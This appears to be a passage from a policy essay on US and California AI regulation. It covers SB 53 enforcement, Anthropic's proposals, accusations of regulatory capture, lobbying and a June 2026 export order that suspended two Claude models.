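The first public accusation of a violation came within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework called for. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the model lacked the autonomy that would make those safeguards necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, wrote on X that the documents did not look ambiguous. The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing state law.

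The case shows the main benefit of SB 53, which is that outsiders could compare OpenAI's conduct with a published promise, and a breach could lead to a fine. It also shows a weakness, because OpenAI wrote the promise and any vagueness in it helps the company. The state might also have to prove that GPT-5.3-Codex took more than 10^26 FLOP to train, since the framework duty concerns frontier models.

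*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), predicts that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions, because the state has no systematic way to check compliance. It also quotes Newsom's verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough."

California has begun to build the verification that legislators removed in 2025. By mid-September 2026, Newsom had signed bills on independent audits (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). According to de Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*, the bills create a system for certifying AI auditors, with a full registry by 2029, but do not yet require an audit of any model.

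The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a November report on implementing SB 53, calls the law a critical first step. It recommends stronger independent evaluation and fuller incident reporting, and says California should prepare for AI systems that automate AI research. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the report, also co-led Newsom's working group and has since joined Anthropic.

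More official evidence will soon be available. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly summaries of safety incidents, and the Attorney General must publish yearly summaries of whistleblower reports, according to the National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026). Both will be anonymous, so readers will learn what kinds of problems occurred but not which companies had them.

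### Anthropic's stricter federal proposal

By June 2026, Anthropic no longer thought transparency was enough. In the essay, Amodei argues that the risks are now clear enough for the government to regulate AI models as it does aircraft. His proposal would require developers of models above a compute threshold to let a qualified third party test them for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks. Amodei cites Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as the clearest evidence that AI had become strategically important. The model's hacking ability had alarmed governments and companies that spring.

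The essay does not specify the threshold, but the policy framework that Anthropic (2026) released with it does.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) | Anthropic's June 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over 10^25 FLOP |
| Financial test | Over $100 million in training costs | Over $500 million in revenue, for the fuller duties only | Over $500 million in yearly AI revenue, or over $1 billion in yearly AI research spending |
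| Outside assessment | Compulsory | Optional | Compulsory |
| Maximum fine | 10% of training compute cost, or 30% for repeat offences | $1 million per violation | Rises with repeat violations and global revenue |
| Changes to scope | By a state board | By the Legislature, after yearly advice | After at least yearly review by a federal agency |

The proposal would treat the three hypothetical developers differently than SB 53 does. Developer C, with $100 billion in revenue and 5 × 10^25 FLOP, would almost certainly be subject to the full rules, because only a small share of its revenue would need to come from AI. Developer A would also be subject to them if it earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research. Developer B would have no duties unless it spent more than $1 billion on AI research, whereas SB 53 at least requires it to report incidents. The proposal's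 lower compute threshold would cover more models, but Anthropic would still exempt small developers, including some that SB 53 covers.

Anthropic now supports several provisions that the Legislature removed from SB 53 in 2025, including independent assessment and whistleblower protection for contractors. It also wants any theft of model weights to count as a critical safety incident. Under SB 53, a theft counts only if it leads to death or injury, so a developer could lose its most dangerous model to a foreign government without having to report it. A bill text dated 22 July also drops this condition (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

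Anthropic's framework keeps a compute threshold for now, but Anthropic accepts that regulators may eventually need one based on capabilities, because dangerous models may become cheaper to train. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would make that change immediately. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the bill defines a frontier model by what it can do, and would give the federal government access to models for testing without requiring government approval before release.

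## The charge of regulatory capture

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation, and that it works mainly for their benefit. One common benefit is protection from new competitors. Part of his evidence was the weight limits US states set for trucks in the early 1930s, which tended to be lower where railways carried freight over short distances and so were most exposed to competition from trucks.

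In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss use the term more narrowly, for cases in which an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. A company that merely profits from a good rule does not meet that definition. Seat-belt makers, for example, gained from laws requiring seat belts, and those laws saved lives. Motives are also a poor guide to whether a rule is good. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, while bootleggers supported them because the bans brought in customers. An AI company can support a rule for both moral and commercial reasons.

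Capture can also weaken regulation. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts, who worried mainly that AI companies would bring about weak rules, no rules, or rules that favoured some goals over others. Anthropic's critics, by contrast, mostly accuse it of seeking too much regulation.

Four questions help to test the charge against the chip submissions and SB 53:

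- Does the rule cost rivals more than it costs Anthropic?
- Did Anthropic shape its terms?
- Does Anthropic gain commercially?
- Is there a good public case for the rule without that gain?

### The dispute with David Sacks

The best-known accusation was a reply to a speech by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) called AI "a real and mysterious creature" and said he was "deeply afraid". He urged the public to force AI companies to release data on jobs, mental health and misaligned systems. He also predicted a crisis that would give policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things", and recommended putting a transparency regime in place before then.

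David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, responded on X on 14 October 2025 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

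Sacks offered no evidence that the fear was insincere. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "aren't faking it". Liron Shapira, an AI safety commentator quoted in the article, accepts that Anthropic's staff are worried but thinks the company benefits from presenting safety as a problem it can solve. The fear can be sincere and still help the company commercially, so the effects of the rules matter more than what Clark believes.

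The claim about state laws is exaggerated. Senator Wiener had already tried to regulate AI developers with SB 1047, and Amodei had mixed feelings about that bill. Anthropic did oppose a ten-year federal ban on state AI laws, but the Senate also rejected it, 99 to 1.

A week after the post, Anthropic published a reply by Amodei that did not name Sacks. Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) reports that the post prompted the reply. Amodei argued that harming start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic because tens of thousands of them were its customers. That is a good answer for start-ups that build products on Claude, but it does not cover the few that train competing models, the ones a capture strategy would target.

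Amodei also wrote that SB 53 exempts any company with less than $500 million in revenue, and that Anthropic had "proposed an early version" of this exemption. The first claim overstates the exemption, since smaller frontier developers must still meet the law's basic requirements.

### What Anthropic gains from chip controls

Chip controls hurt Anthropic's Chinese rivals far more than they hurt Anthropic. The diffusion rule would also have limited developers in countries such as India and Israel. But OpenAI, Google and other American developers would have had the same advantages as Anthropic, so the controls protect a national industry more than one company.

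Anthropic had little success shaping the terms. The Biden administration had published the diffusion rule before Anthropic commented on it, and the Trump administration withdrew it despite Anthropic's plea. The H20 restriction that Anthropic had requested lasted about three months. In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, Anthropic wrote that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its own March submission, but it still had to ask for strict export controls.

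Anthropic's commercial gain from these policies is large. If chips stay as scarce as Anthropic told BIS they would, chips that Nvidia cannot sell abroad, or the factory capacity that would have made them, could help supply American developers. Export controls also hold back Chinese models that compete with Claude on price. Anthropic's March submission also asked for 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027, and the company would be among the main users of the data centres that run on it.

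Anthropic's investors have mixed interests in export controls. Amazon had put $8 billion into the company by the end of 2024, and Google is another large investor. Both design their own AI chips and rent them to Anthropic, so limits on Nvidia's sales to China cost them little. Nvidia does lose sales under those limits, and in November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. About two weeks later, Chhabra was urging the Senate to keep H200-class chips from China, so the deal evidently did not change Anthropic's position.

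Anthropic has also accepted a financial cost. In the October reply, Amodei described it as the only frontier AI company to restrict sales of its services to Chinese-controlled companies, at the expense of "significant short-term revenue". But the restriction also partly protects Anthropic's business, because it makes training on Claude's outputs harder for Chinese competitors.

The public case for export controls depends on whether a US lead in AI matters for security and whether controls preserve it. People with no stake in Anthropic believe both, including CNAS and the large House majority that voted to control cloud access. Critics such as Jeffrey Ding dispute the assumptions about timing, an objection that doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives. Companies that want less regulation have also benefited from invoking the threat from China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington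 an AI race* quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who warned of Chinese dominance in an essay opposing AI safety rules. Officials therefore have reason to discount AI companies' claims about China and rely more on independent evidence about chips and smuggling.

### What Anthropic gains from SB 53

SB 53 is a poor barrier to new competitors because it puts its heaviest duties on large companies, including Anthropic. The maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which Anthropic took in about every 75 minutes at the $7 billion annual rate that Amodei reported in October 2025. A fine of that size is too small to seriously handicap a large rival.

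The law costs Anthropic less than it would cost a competitor with no safety framework, because it largely codifies what Anthropic already did. But the other leading developers also had safety frameworks, and a new competitor wouldn't need one until its revenue exceeded $500 million, when it could pay for the work.

Anthropic did influence the law's terms. The best evidence is Amodei's account that the company proposed an early form of the small-firm exemption. But that exemption makes it easier for new companies to enter the market, and it leaves Anthropic with duties that its smallest competitors don't have. A company trying to shut out start-ups would have wanted the law to cover small firms too.

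Transparency rules give Anthropic some commercial advantage. Rivals can no longer save money by ending their disclosures, and Anthropic, which markets itself on safety, benefits when customers can compare safety policies. The public case for transparency does not depend on either advantage, and Newsom's expert group and the American Enterprise Institute also favoured it.

Anthropic's later conduct is evidence against the suspicion that it backed a mild law to head off a stricter one, which would be the kind of capture that Wei's experts feared. In 2026 it endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and let the state's attorney general sue for penalties. OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). But stricter rules also raise fixed costs,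 which large companies can bear more easily, so the capture charge is stronger against Anthropic's 2026 proposals than against SB 53.

### Lobbying and campaign money

Anthropic's disclosed spending on federal lobbying rose from $720,000 in 2024 to a little over $3 million in 2025. OpenAI spent about the same in 2025, and Meta about $26 million.

Anthropic has spent much more on elections. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI transparency rules and chip export controls. A rival political committee, Leading the Future, raised $125 million in 2025, much of it from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wants lighter rules and opposes state-by-state regulation.

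The $20 million shows that Anthropic is trying hard to influence both kinds of policy examined here, but not that the policies are bad for the public. Opponents with at least as much commercial interest had six times as much money, so a politician who votes for AI rules may anger a richer group of AI investors than the one they please.

### Open models and the September essay

In July 2026 the accusations turned to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had come close to American frontier performance, and US officials were considering restrictions on Chinese models. Sacks and other critics warned that extra scrutiny of open models could entrench the largest companies. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and dozens of others signed a letter defending open weights. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight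 AI ban* (2026) described Anthropic as the most prominent holdout. How's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei denies call to ban open-weight models* reports that Amazon's cloud division also signed, so the signatories included two of Anthropic's main investors, Google and Amazon.

Amodei replied in a post published by Anthropic that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He wrote that banning US businesses from using them would protect American AI companies from competition, which had never been the goal, and would do little to stop criminals. Anthropic instead wanted tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

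The denial fits Anthropic's record in 2025, when it defended a diffusion rule that exempted published weights. But the same test may still be harder for open models to pass. Amodei notes that developers struggle to put safeguards on open weights and cannot withdraw the weights after release. If regulators count those risks, they will block more open models than closed ones, and Anthropic sells closed ones. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, calls the position defensible in principle but notes that it also suits a well-funded lab. The letter's signatories have interests too, since several sell the chips or cloud services that people use to run open models.

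The criticism grew in September, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. The plan has three steps:

1. Frontier companies give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democracies coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
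3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of wanting to "stop open source and concentrate enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic". Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) repeats that remark from the BBC and cites several Chinese critics. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said Amodei wanted restrictions to protect Anthropic from cheaper open models. Liu Shaoshan, a researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said portraying AI as decisive for national security raises barriers to entry and AI companies' valuations. Global Times is a state newspaper, and the Chinese government opposes the controls. Even so, Xiao is right that Chinese open models threaten Anthropic's business.

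Some American critics want regulation but do not trust Anthropic to design it. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, rejects President Trump's view that AI needs no regulation but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning that competition while preparing to sell shares to the public and promoting a potential market of $30 trillion.

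Coordination between companies is the part of the plan most open to abuse. Amodei writes that it would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If every company accepted the same speed limit, the current leaders could stay ahead for longer. A limit that applied only above a certain capability would instead let others catch up. The effect on competition depends on who sets the limit and whom it binds. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include speed limits, testing and audits. This would be less open to abuse than a private agreement, unless legislators simply adopted the leading companies' preferred terms.

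### The June 2026 export order

By then, the US government had used export controls against Anthropic itself. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to ensure it complied. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

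Officials say they tried persuasion before imposing export controls. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that two days after Fable's release, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House about concerns that users could bypass the model's safeguards. A person familiar with the discussions said Amazon was responding to a request for feedback. Senior officials then spent 24 hours urging Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, later said that Anthropic refused and was under export controls within two hours (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). Another official blamed the controls on the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

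Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes that the danger justified the order. According to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials had described only a narrow weakness that revealed no capabilities beyond those of other public models. The company cited thousands of hours of testing before release, some of it with the US government. It repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

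Commerce lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

Anthropic had asked in 2025 for export limits on certain model weights, so critics could say that it got what it wanted. But the diffusion rule's weight controls would have left foreign customers free to use American models online, and the June order took that away. Anthropic had helped make the case for applying export controls to advanced models, but it had no say in how officials applied them to its own products.

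The episode is strong evidence against the claim that Anthropic had captured the federal government, which took the company's newest models off the market within days of release. It is weaker evidence on whether Anthropic was trying to do so. Michael made a version of that accusation in October, when he described companies that ask the government to stop them so that rivals do not get there first. Even some opponents of Anthropic's policies thought the order went too far. R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation* (2026) quotes two free-market analysts, Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, who objected to the escalation "even if you disagree with Anthropic's regulatory strategy".
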